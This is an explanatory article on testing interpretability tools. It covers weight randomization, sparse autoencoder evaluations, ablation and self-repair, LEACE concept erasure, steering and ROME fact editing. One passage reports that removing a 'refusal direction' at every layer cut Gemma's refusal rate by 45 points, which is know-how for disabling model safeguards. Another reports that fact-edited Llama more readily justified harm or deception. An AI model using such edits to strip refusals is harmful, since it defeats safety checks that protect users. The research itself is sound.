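Cascading randomization begins at the output, so most of the network is still trained in the early steps. The network is then f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower, trained part and g is the upper, randomized part. If φ doesn't respond to some pixel, then f doesn't either, whatever g is. A good map should therefore give that pixel a score near zero before and after the edit. Binder and colleagues showed this on VGG-16, another photograph classifier, by randomizing everything above layer 12. The surface of a lake, a patch of skin and an area of grass were irrelevant in the maps both before and after randomization.

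Some networks are even harder to disrupt from the top. ResNets have skip connections, which copy a layer's input and add it to the output further on, much as the residual stream does in a language model. The copy is preserved even when the weights it bypasses are random. Randomizing a single layer of a 34-layer ResNet left its scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the original scores. The edit failed its manipulation check because it changed the model less than the tester intended, so a map that stayed much the same was partly right.

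Only full randomization removes everything the network learned, and even that leaves the architecture unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks that started from random weights and saw only a single image could remove noise from it or fill in missing parts. They conclude that a method that fails the test may still reveal something about the architecture, and that people should use it only where knowing the architecture is enough.

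### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, redesigned the test to deal with these objections. Their first version, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), addresses noise by running the tool on 50 noisy copies of each image and averaging the maps before comparing them. They also randomized the layers from the bottom up, so that the random layers receive the raw image rather than features already extracted by trained layers.

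Averaging made gradient maps look more similar before and after randomization, as expected if noise had exaggerated the change. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. On these figures, noise explains a small part of the differences between methods.

The second version, Efficient MPRT, compares no pairs of maps at all. It sorts the values in a map into bins and calculates their entropy, which is low when most values fall into a few bins and high when they are spread out. Writing H for the entropy before randomization and H′ for the entropy after the whole network has been randomized, the score is

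(H′ − H) / H

If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. An edge detector scores 0 because its output doesn't change. A tool that returns random noise also scores about 0, because its maps are equally disordered both times, so noise no longer earns a good score automatically. This score requires an extra assumption, that a faithful map of a random network must be more disordered than a map of the trained one. The assumption is plausible but unproven, and Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that the score may vary with factors such as the size of the object in the picture.

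With this score, Guided Backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, contrary to the 2018 result. No method was best across the four combinations of network and dataset, and in some combinations random noise narrowly outranked Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Every method's maps changed to some degree when the weights did, so Hedström and colleagues consider all the methods to have passed the yes-or-no version of the test, although all scored poorly in absolute terms.

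They also checked whether each test gave stable results under minor disturbances to the input or model and different results under severe ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69. At least one of the new versions beat it in all 16 comparisons, sometimes by as little as 0.001. The new versions are therefore somewhat more reliable, but not reliable enough to settle a ranking. The requirement that a good map be sensitive to the model's weights has held up better than the 2018 rankings. Binder and colleagues explicitly accept it, and dispute only what a tester can conclude from how much the map changes.

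### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The standard analysis had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-search methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's own example, a simple probe used the activations of a fully randomized BERT to predict whether film reviews were positive, and did so more accurately than guessing.

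A sentiment probe can be accurate even on a random network, because the network's activations still carry information about input words such as "terrible." The probe's accuracy therefore isn't evidence that the network learned to recognize sentiment.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a large test of this kind on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate SAEs on the activations of several versions of each model:

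- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token at the input) left in place
- a control, in which the model was trained but every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector

They then scored the features by *automated interpretability*. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. The model is then given more examples with some tokens highlighted, and uses the description to judge which highlights are correct. The more accurate its judgments, the higher the feature's score.

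For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider for smaller models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found that such scores differed between trained and random single-layer transformers.

The control suggests that the scores come from features for individual tokens. Even a random network represents each token by the same vector every time, so an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday", and a description of that feature will predict its activations well. Heap and colleagues also argue mathematically that random weights preserve sparse structure. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few active features, x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zeros and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives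 Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but z is still mostly zeros, so an SAE can still find sparse structure. Their experiments with small random networks suggest that such networks may even make data sparser, but they don't settle whether preserving or increasing sparsity matters more in transformers.

So the descriptions may well have been accurate in both cases, and the SAEs' reports did change. Heap and colleagues used entropy again, this time to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. But the score that researchers use to judge SAEs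 didn't respond to the edit. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still capture much more from trained models than from random ones.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations for SAEs, made a similar comparison with more kinds of score. They trained one group of SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B and another on the same layer of the untrained model. The results differed by metric:

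- Sparse probing picks the single feature, or the few features, that best match a concept such as a profession, and checks how well they classify texts. SAEs on the trained model did far better.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse, say, profession with gender, and deletes the features linked to gender. The trained model's SAEs again did far better.
- Automated interpretability favored the trained model only slightly.
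- Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features for one class and checks that classifiers for the other classes still work. It favored the random model.

Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the last result. The metric measures changes in probe accuracy, which starts lower on a random model. Without an SAE, a probe was 94% accurate on the trained model's activations and 84% accurate on the random model's. This difference also complicates the good result for sparse probing, since part of the trained model's advantage comes from its activations and would appear with any reasonable tool. Still, a score that separates the two models has at least responded to the edit. Heap and colleagues mention another case, from earlier work by Karvonen and others on chess-playing models, where SAEs did much better on trained models than on random ones. They suggest that useful concepts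 in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be as rare in the data as individual words are in text, so a random network wouldn't produce features for them by default.

### Randomizing the tool instead of the subject

In all these tests, the subject model gets random weights. But an SAE also has weights, and a tester can randomize those without changing the subject model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026). An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction and adds up the active ones to rebuild the original activation. The researchers trained three restricted versions. One had fixed random decoder directions. Another had a fixed random encoder, except that training could adjust the threshold at which features become active. In the third,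 called Soft-Frozen, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

A partly random SAE scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. Their scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. In the causal editing test, a tester transfers feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

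These figures come from different handicapped versions, and no single version does well on everything. These are the results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
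| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Training clearly improved the scores in the first column, which measure the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE can rebuild. Across three layers in two models, and two types of SAE, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. "Nearly matches" is therefore a fairer summary than "matches". Only about 30% of the random encoder's features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, which is also much worse than the headline suggests.

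The Soft-Frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, and training can determine where that component points. Korznikov and colleagues partly answered this objection by raising the minimum cosine similarity to 0.95, which cuts the perpendicular component to at most about 0.31. Sparse probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68, so most of the performance did not depend on the extra freedom.

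The size of the dictionary probably explains much of this. The SAEs on Gemma had 73,728 features, and sparse probing picks the best of them for each concept, so some will match by chance. The causal editing test trains a mask to choose which features to transfer, so it can build a working edit from directions that mean little individually. In an experiment with artificial data, where the researchers knew all 3,200 true features, three of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

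Randomizing the subject and randomizing the tool test different things. In the notation used earlier, Heap and colleagues compared T(M, x) with T(M′, x), where M′ has random weights. Korznikov and colleagues kept M and compared two tools, T and T′. The handicapped SAEs' good scores show that a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's real features. They don't show that the SAE's reports are independent of the subject, because a handicapped SAE still reads a trained model's activations and part of it has learned from them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training the three handicapped versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each metric.

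### What a pass shows

A tool that passes full randomization depends on the subject model's weights in some way, but almost any dependence is enough to pass. A program that reported the average size of a network's weights would pass whenever that average differed between the random and trained weights. Heap and colleagues' randomization method, which preserves each matrix's mean and variance, would catch that program, but not one that relied on some other statistic.

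*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting for random networks a low bar and lists finer comparisons, such as randomizing a single block or using a checkpoint from partway through training. These narrow down which part of the network, or which stage of training, a finding depends on, but each still changes many things at once.

Suppose a tool's flattery score drops to zero when the tester randomizes a language model's weights. The model now produces gibberish, so it no longer flatters, sounds friendly, answers questions or writes English. A tool that measured friendliness or fluency instead of flattery would show the same drop. To find out whether the score tracks flattery, the tester has to change how much the model flatters without changing its friendliness or fluency.

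## What do ablation and steering guarantee about the changed model?

Ablation and steering are much narrower edits than randomizing the weights. They guarantee only that the value at one point in the computation changes, and every later layer then processes the new value. They don't guarantee the change in behavior that the tester usually wants, such as less flattery.

### The operations

An attention layer consists of several *heads*, which work in parallel and add up their outputs. Let c be the output of one head, or of any other component. A tester can ablate it in three ways:

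- Zero ablation replaces c with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces c with its average over many texts.
- Resample ablation replaces c with the value it takes on a different, usually unrelated text.

The other two edits act on the activation h. If d is a direction of length 1, then h·d measures how far h extends along d. Removing the direction means

h ← h − (h·d)d

and steering means

h ← h + αd

where α sets the strength. Take h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), so h·d = 3. Removal gives (0, 4), and steering with α = 5 gives (8, 4).

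| Edit | What is certain | What the tester hopes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a component | Its own output for this text no longer reaches later layers | The model can't do what the component helped with |
| Removing a direction | At this layer and token, h·d is 0 | The information is gone |
| Steering | At this layer and token, h·d is higher by α | The model acts as it would if the concept had come up naturally |

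Setting h·d to 0 at one layer and one token doesn't guarantee that the information stays removed, because later layers can write along d again and attention can bring the information back from other tokens. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) describes an experiment in which the edit was meant to stop Gemma 2 2B-IT, a small chat model, from refusing instructions. Removing a "refusal direction" at one layer and one token lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered the rate by 45 points.

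The replacement value matters too, because 0 is not necessarily a neutral value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons whose activation separates true statements from false ones. They place every replacement value v on a single scale,

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on a true statement and its false twin, and Δ is the false value minus the true one. For the true statement, λ = 1 means that nothing has changed, 0 means that the true-or-false signal is gone, and −1 means that the neuron has the value it would take on the false twin.

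Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4 and Δ is −4. Zero ablation gives λ = −2, so the signal now points to "false" more strongly than it does on the false statement itself. If the neuron's average activation over many texts is 5, mean ablation gives λ = 0.5 and leaves half the signal in place. A tester might call both edits "removing the neuron", but they change the signal in quite different ways.

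### Self-repair

Later layers may also make up for what the tester removed, which researchers call *self-repair*. The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) measured the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The preference was 2.57, and ablating the three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

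McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same thing in a model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and took two measurements for each layer:

- The *direct effect* is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer when it goes straight through the final output step.
- The *total effect* is how much that logit actually changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers run on the result. They used resample ablation, with replacement values from 15 other prompts.

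For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since losing a layer should also harm any later layer that relies on it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer's logit down, also pushed it down less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

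That figure is an average and doesn't work as a correction factor. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

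Some of this repair comes from normalization rather than from other components. Before its final step, a language model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Accounts of the stream often omit this step for simplicity, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up what remains of each logit. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, and the division now leaves everything 2% larger. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so the drop is 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough indication. They advise against zero ablation, which disturbs the stream's size most.

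Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does. In their account, the parts that seem to compensate for an ablated component were already working against it, so nothing switches on after the ablation. If component P adds 1.0 to a logit and a later component responds to P by subtracting 0.7, deleting P also removes the subtraction. The logit then drops by only 0.3, as if another component had made up the remaining 0.7. They tested this on four models that had to judge statements true or false, reducing the signal in the main neurons in stages. Of 81 later neurons and directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded in proportion to it, and 52 of those were *counterweights* like the later component in the example.

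This is good evidence that counterweights are common in that task, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsehood. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response there, so how much it explains evidently depends on the setting.

The disagreement matters when testing a tool that ranks components by importance. A counterweight is active in the intact model, so a tool could detect it before any edit. But Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can be identical for a fully dormant backup and a component that does nothing. They therefore measure how much the effect of ablating a head grows once the three main heads are removed. This method scored 0.94 at identifying GPT-2's backup heads, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The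 best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

### When a correct tool looks wrong

Ablating the three heads in GPT-2 still leaves "Mary" ahead by more than 2 logits, so a tool that reports which word the model is about to write should still report "Mary". A tester who expects "Mary" to vanish from the report would mark the tool as wrong when it is right. Measuring the model's answers after the ablation and before reading the report would prevent this mistake, because it would show that the edit had failed its manipulation check.

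A tester can check a report about behavior by measuring behavior, but checking a report about components takes a different measurement. If a tool gives a head an importance of 0.5 and ablation lowers the logit by 0.2, the tool may have correctly reported the head's direct effect while the tester measured its total effect. If the tool lists the heads that supply "Mary", its list should change after the ablation from the three main heads to the backups, even though the model's answer stays the same.

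### An edit with a proof

Most ablations come with no guarantee about information. Linear concept erasure does, for one class of readers. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, start from a theorem about activations X and labels Z, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. These statements are equivalent:

1. No linear classifier predicts Z from X with a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function.
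2. The average activation is the same for every label.
3. Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every label.

The second statement implies the first. The usual loss functions for training probes are convex, meaning they curve upward. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. A linear classifier's average prediction for a group is its prediction at the group's average activation. If all groups share the same average activation, that prediction is the same for every group, so the classifier can't do better than the best constant prediction.

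It is therefore enough to make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this with

x ← x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the overall average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all the edits of this linear form that equalize the averages, LEACE moves the activations least in mean squared distance.

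Plain removal, h ← h − (h·d)d, also makes the average activations for two labels equal if d points from one average to the other. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits are the same when the activations have zero mean, equal variance in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. Real activations rarely meet these conditions, so plain removal usually changes them more than necessary.

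The theorem gives testers a rare thing, an exact prediction of what a tool should report. Suppose a tester erases sentiment at layer 10 and trains a new linear probe on the same edited activations. If 60% of the reviews are positive, the fully trained probe must give every review a 60% chance of being positive. A linear probe trained before the edit must now give positive and negative reviews the same average score. Any deviation beyond rounding error means there is a mistake in the training or the test code.

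The first limit of the guarantee is that it doesn't cover nonlinear readers. Suppose that after erasure all positive reviews have the value 0 on some coordinate, while half of the negative ones have −1 and the other half +1. Both averages are 0, so the theorem applies, but a reader that squares the value can separate the two groups perfectly. Even the rule "negative if above 0.5" gets three quarters right when the groups are equally large, because the theorem is about convex losses, not accuracy at a hand-picked cutoff. A verbalizer is a deep network and therefore nonlinear, so if it still reports sentiment after LEACE, it may be correct.

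He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, describe two more limits. The averages are exactly equal only on the data used to fit the eraser, so a probe may beat guessing on new data. Information can also survive within subgroups. They erased the presence of a chest tube from representations of 19,237 chest X-rays. Tubes are much more common in patients with a collapsed lung (1,253 of the 1,423 X-rays with a tube also showed a collapsed lung). After LEACE, tubes could still be detected among patients with the same diagnosis. They prove that if two labels are associated, any edit that removes the linear signal for the first, both overall and within each group defined by the second, also destroys the linear signal for the second. A tool that has other information about the text, such as its topic, might exploit what remains.

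Erasing a concept with LEACE at one layer also doesn't stop later layers from recomputing it. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced *concept scrubbing*, which erases the concept at the input to every layer, fitting each eraser on activations that the earlier erasers have already changed. When they scrubbed parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from LLaMA-7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the loss of directions alone doesn't explain the damage. SAL, an older erasure method, raised the error to 3.24, so a tester who used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

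### Steering tests control

Steering doesn't aim to remove anything, so no erasure theorem applies. Researchers usually conclude that it worked because the model's behavior changed. Che and Li examined what this evidence supports, using an SAE feature that Ferrando and colleagues published in 2025. The feature tends to be active when Gemma 2 2B-IT processes the name of a film, song, city or basketball player it has no information about. Steering with the feature makes the model decline to answer more often. Che and Li confirmed this on 400 questions about such names, where the share declined rose from 33% to 79%.

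However, the steering vector was about twice as long as the activation it was added to, and it pushed the feature to a typical value of 117.8. On 400 similar questions without steering, 95% of the values were below 15.8 and the highest was 31.7. Che and Li then set the feature directly, at the last token of the name only. A value of 15.5, high but natural, raised the share of questions the model declined from 37% to 38.5%, a change within the margin of error. A value of 117.8 raised it to 49%.

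Their main test, *paired interchange*, uses only values that occur on real inputs. They matched questions about unknown names with similar questions about known ones. *Installation* copies the feature's value from the unknown-name question into the known-name one, and *removal* copies it the other way. Each result is a share of the natural difference:

installation = (rate for known names after copying − rate for known names) / (rate for unknown names − rate for known names)

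The natural difference on the 148 pairs was 27.7 percentage points. Installation reproduced 12% of it, or about 3 points, and removal eliminated 7%. Neither result was clearly different from zero. A third test, *rescue*, changes the behavior by editing an earlier layer, then restores the feature's natural value and measures how much of the change this undoes.

| What they edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
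|---|---|---|---|
| Published unknown-name feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Direction between the averages for known and unknown names, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| The same kind of direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 features for subject–verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The last row shows the tests can give a strong positive result. In the Llama row, the direction's natural value is almost enough to produce the behavior, yet removing the direction hardly changes the behavior. Che and Li acknowledge that self-repair may be the reason, so a low removal score may understate how much a model uses a direction.

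Che and Li conclude that steering tests whether an edit can change the behavior (*control*), not whether the model's own computation depends on the feature (*use*). A very large vector may affect later layers in ways that natural activations never do. Their evidence covers a handful of representations in small models, and with 148 pairs the estimates for the published feature are imprecise. But the difference between 117.8 and 31.7 doesn't depend on the sample of pairs, and anyone who steers a model can make the same comparison.

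Steering is still a valid way to test a tool, provided the tester claims no more than the edit supports. If the model declines more questions and the tool's reading rises, the tool has responded to a real change. It may still be useless on ordinary text, where the feature's typical value is about 5. Conversely, a tool developed on natural activations may give a strange report on an activation that no text would produce, which is little evidence about its normal accuracy.

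### Circular tests

A tester needs a direction to remove or steer along, and the easiest place to get one is the tool itself. This makes the test worthless. Suppose a linear probe gives the score w·h + b, and the tester removes the probe's own direction, d = w/‖w‖. The new score is

w·h − (h·d)(w·d) + b = w·h − w·h + b = b

So the probe gives the same score for every text, and the tester reports that it detected the loss of sentiment. But the calculation doesn't depend on w being related to sentiment, so a probe with random weights would also pass.

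The changed model may still contain the sentiment information. An older erasure method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a probe and removes what it uses. When Belrose and colleagues applied it to parts of speech in BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a new probe still did better than always guessing the most common class. After the first round, the first probe would have failed even though other probes could clearly still find the information.

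Steering can be circular in the same way. Adding αd raises the probe's score by α(w·d), regardless of what the model does with the change. In Che and Li's experiment, each unit of steering along the feature's output direction raised the SAE's score for that feature by about 0.28, so steering with α = 400 had to raise it by about 113. Only the change in the model's answers provided new information, because the rise in the feature's score followed from the arithmetic.

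LEACE can also produce a circular test. He and colleagues point out that people often check an eraser by training a linear probe on the erased data and confirming that it does no better than guessing. The theorem already guarantees this result on the data used to fit the eraser. The check is useful for testing the code, but it doesn't show whether the erasure works on new data or against other readers.

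To avoid circularity, the tester can derive the edit independently of the tool, for example by computing a direction from labeled texts that the tool did not use. Che and Li did this when they fitted their known–unknown directions on separate names. This approach is safest if the tool works differently, because even a difference of averages and a linear probe may give nearly parallel directions when fitted to similar texts.

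Another option is to copy a whole activation from one input to another, which requires no direction. Over 500 pairs of questions, Gemma was 11.2 percentage points more accurate when the question used a thing's common name ("Battlefield Play4Free") than when it used a rare one ("BFP4F"). Copying the whole activation at the name's last token from the common-name question into the rare-name one raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the value of a published "known name" feature lowered it by 0.2 points. The whole-activation edit uses values from a real input, has a measured effect on behavior and does not depend on the SAE. A tester could therefore use it to check whether the report from the SAE, or from any other tool, changes when the model gains access to what it knows.

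Editing an earlier layer than the one the tool reads also helps. If the tester steers at layer 10 and the tool reads layer 10, the tool's input contains the vector the tester added. Steering at layer 5 only partly solves this, because each layer adds to the residual stream and much of the vector may still be there at layer 10. Fine-tuning the weights avoids inserting a vector but gives the tester less control over what changes.

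Any sham edit should match the real one in more than size. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real three in damage to the task, effect on the output and depth. Ablating these sets exposed the backup heads no better than guessing (a score of 0.40). The backup heads were therefore responding to the loss of the real three, not to damage in general. A tester can likewise require a tool's report to distinguish the intended edit from an equally harmful one elsewhere.

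### Looking for side effects

In a manipulation check, a tester can only measure the side effects they think of. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated the search. Their method works on any two models that produce text:

1. Group prompts by topic and have both models answer them.
2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
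3. Give the description to another language model, which has to judge from new answers which of the two models wrote each one.
4. Keep the descriptions that help it do so, after a statistical correction for the number of descriptions tested.

To test the method, researchers gave one copy of a model hidden instructions to adopt a certain personality. The method identified the right personality in all four runs for each of 36 personalities, although only about 65% of the individual topics revealed it.

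The researchers then tried the automated search on real edits. They made ten changes to Llama-3-8B using ROME, a method that rewrites individual facts in a model's weights. A standard personality test with yes-or-no answers detected almost no difference, but the automated search found several. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model also endorsed domination more often and was more willing to justify harm or deception.

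The result was milder in a second case, a version of Llama-2-7B trained to forget Harry Potter. The search found no differences on personality prompts, but about 10 of 50 descriptions were confirmed on prompts about people and other named things. The retrained model left more answers blank and made more factual errors.

The search can find only what its prompts bring out. A description that passes step 4 helps to tell the models apart, but parts of it may still be false. The study also doesn't establish why ten factual edits would affect a model's ethics. Still, the result is a reason for caution about locality relations. If a tool reports that the edited model has become more willing to deceive, a tester who assumes the edits changed only ten facts would count this as a false alarm, even though it may be accurate.

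## What else should change when a single fact is edited?

Pope and colleagues studied ten edits that should each have changed only one answer, but they also found shifts in the model's responses on politics and ethics. The edits were made with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single weight matrix. The math of that change helps explain why an edit can disturb unrelated facts and fail to update others that follow directly from the edited one.

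### How ROME rewrites a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). They treat an MLP layer as a store of such facts. The first of the layer's two weight matrices, followed by a nonlinear step, turns the activation at a token into a vector k, the *key*. The second matrix, W, turns the key into a *value*, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. On this view, the key at the last token of "Space Needle" identifies the subject, and the value carries what the layer has stored about it, including the city.

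To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME makes the matrix return a new value v\* for the key k\* while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The columns of K and V are the existing keys and values, and Ŵ is the edited matrix. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C = KKᵀ records how keys vary together, and ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. An edit takes three steps:

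1. To find k\*, run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and average the keys at the name's last token.
2. To find v\*, search by gradient descent for an output vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
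3. Compute Ŵ and put it in place of W.

In a two-dimensional example where C is the identity matrix and W returns every key unchanged, setting k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 3) gives Λ = (−1, 3). The edited matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 3), as intended, and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. But it also sends (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with k\*, to (0, 2.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8). In general, the edit changes the value for a key k by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. At the edited layer, the disturbance to another fact therefore depends on how its key overlaps with k\*, regardless of what the two facts mean. The objective does not require the consequences of the new fact to change.

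ROME was precise by the tests that Meng and colleagues used. They inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and the model then rated the new object as more likely than the old one essentially every time, and for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it rated the correct object as more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text saying that he invented the first vaccine. It still wrongly gave astronomy as the physicist Robert Millikan's field, as it had before the edit.

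### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argued that such tests are too narrow because a new fact has consequences. They define the *ripple effects* of an edit as the facts that a model must add, change or delete to match the world as it would be after the edit. Suppose a tester takes a model that has Lionel Messi playing for Paris Saint-Germain and moves him to Inter Miami. Cohen and colleagues' six criteria would then apply as follows:

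| Criterion | What the edited model should do | With Messi at Inter Miami |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Change facts that follow by a logical rule | Other Inter Miami players now have him as a teammate |
| Compositionality I | Combine the edit with facts about the new object | His club plays in Major League Soccer and is based in the United States |
| Compositionality II | Combine the edit with facts that lead to the subject | The captain of Argentina plays for Inter Miami |
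| Subject aliasing | Apply the edit to the subject's other names | "Leo Messi" plays for Inter Miami |
| Preservation | Keep the other items when an edit adds one to a list | Barcelona is still among the clubs he has played for |
| Relation specificity | Keep unrelated facts about the subject | He was born in Rosario |

The RippleEdits benchmark has 4,000 edits by the paper's breakdown (its abstract gives 5,000), with roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit. An edit counted only if the model gave the new answer afterward, and a question counted only if the model had known the relevant facts beforehand. Even so, three editing methods, including ROME, averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy across the models. Accuracy varied widely by criterion. It never fell below 86.8% on aliases, but ROME's accuracy on logical generalization in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts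 and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence that begins "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. On LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, this method scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. So the model could get many of the consequences right when the fact was in the prompt, but often didn't after ROME's edit.

More recent editors have not solved the problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editors on GPT-J with RippleEdits in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, the edited model gave the correct new answer for 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, and went from a right answer to a wrong one on 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit, a newer method than ROME, updated more of the facts that should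 change (66.8% against 60.5%) but also damaged more of those that should stay the same (71.2% against 65.9%). Damage was more common when the keys of these facts were close to the edited key. The arithmetic of the update would suggest this pattern, but Huang and colleagues describe it only as a correlation.

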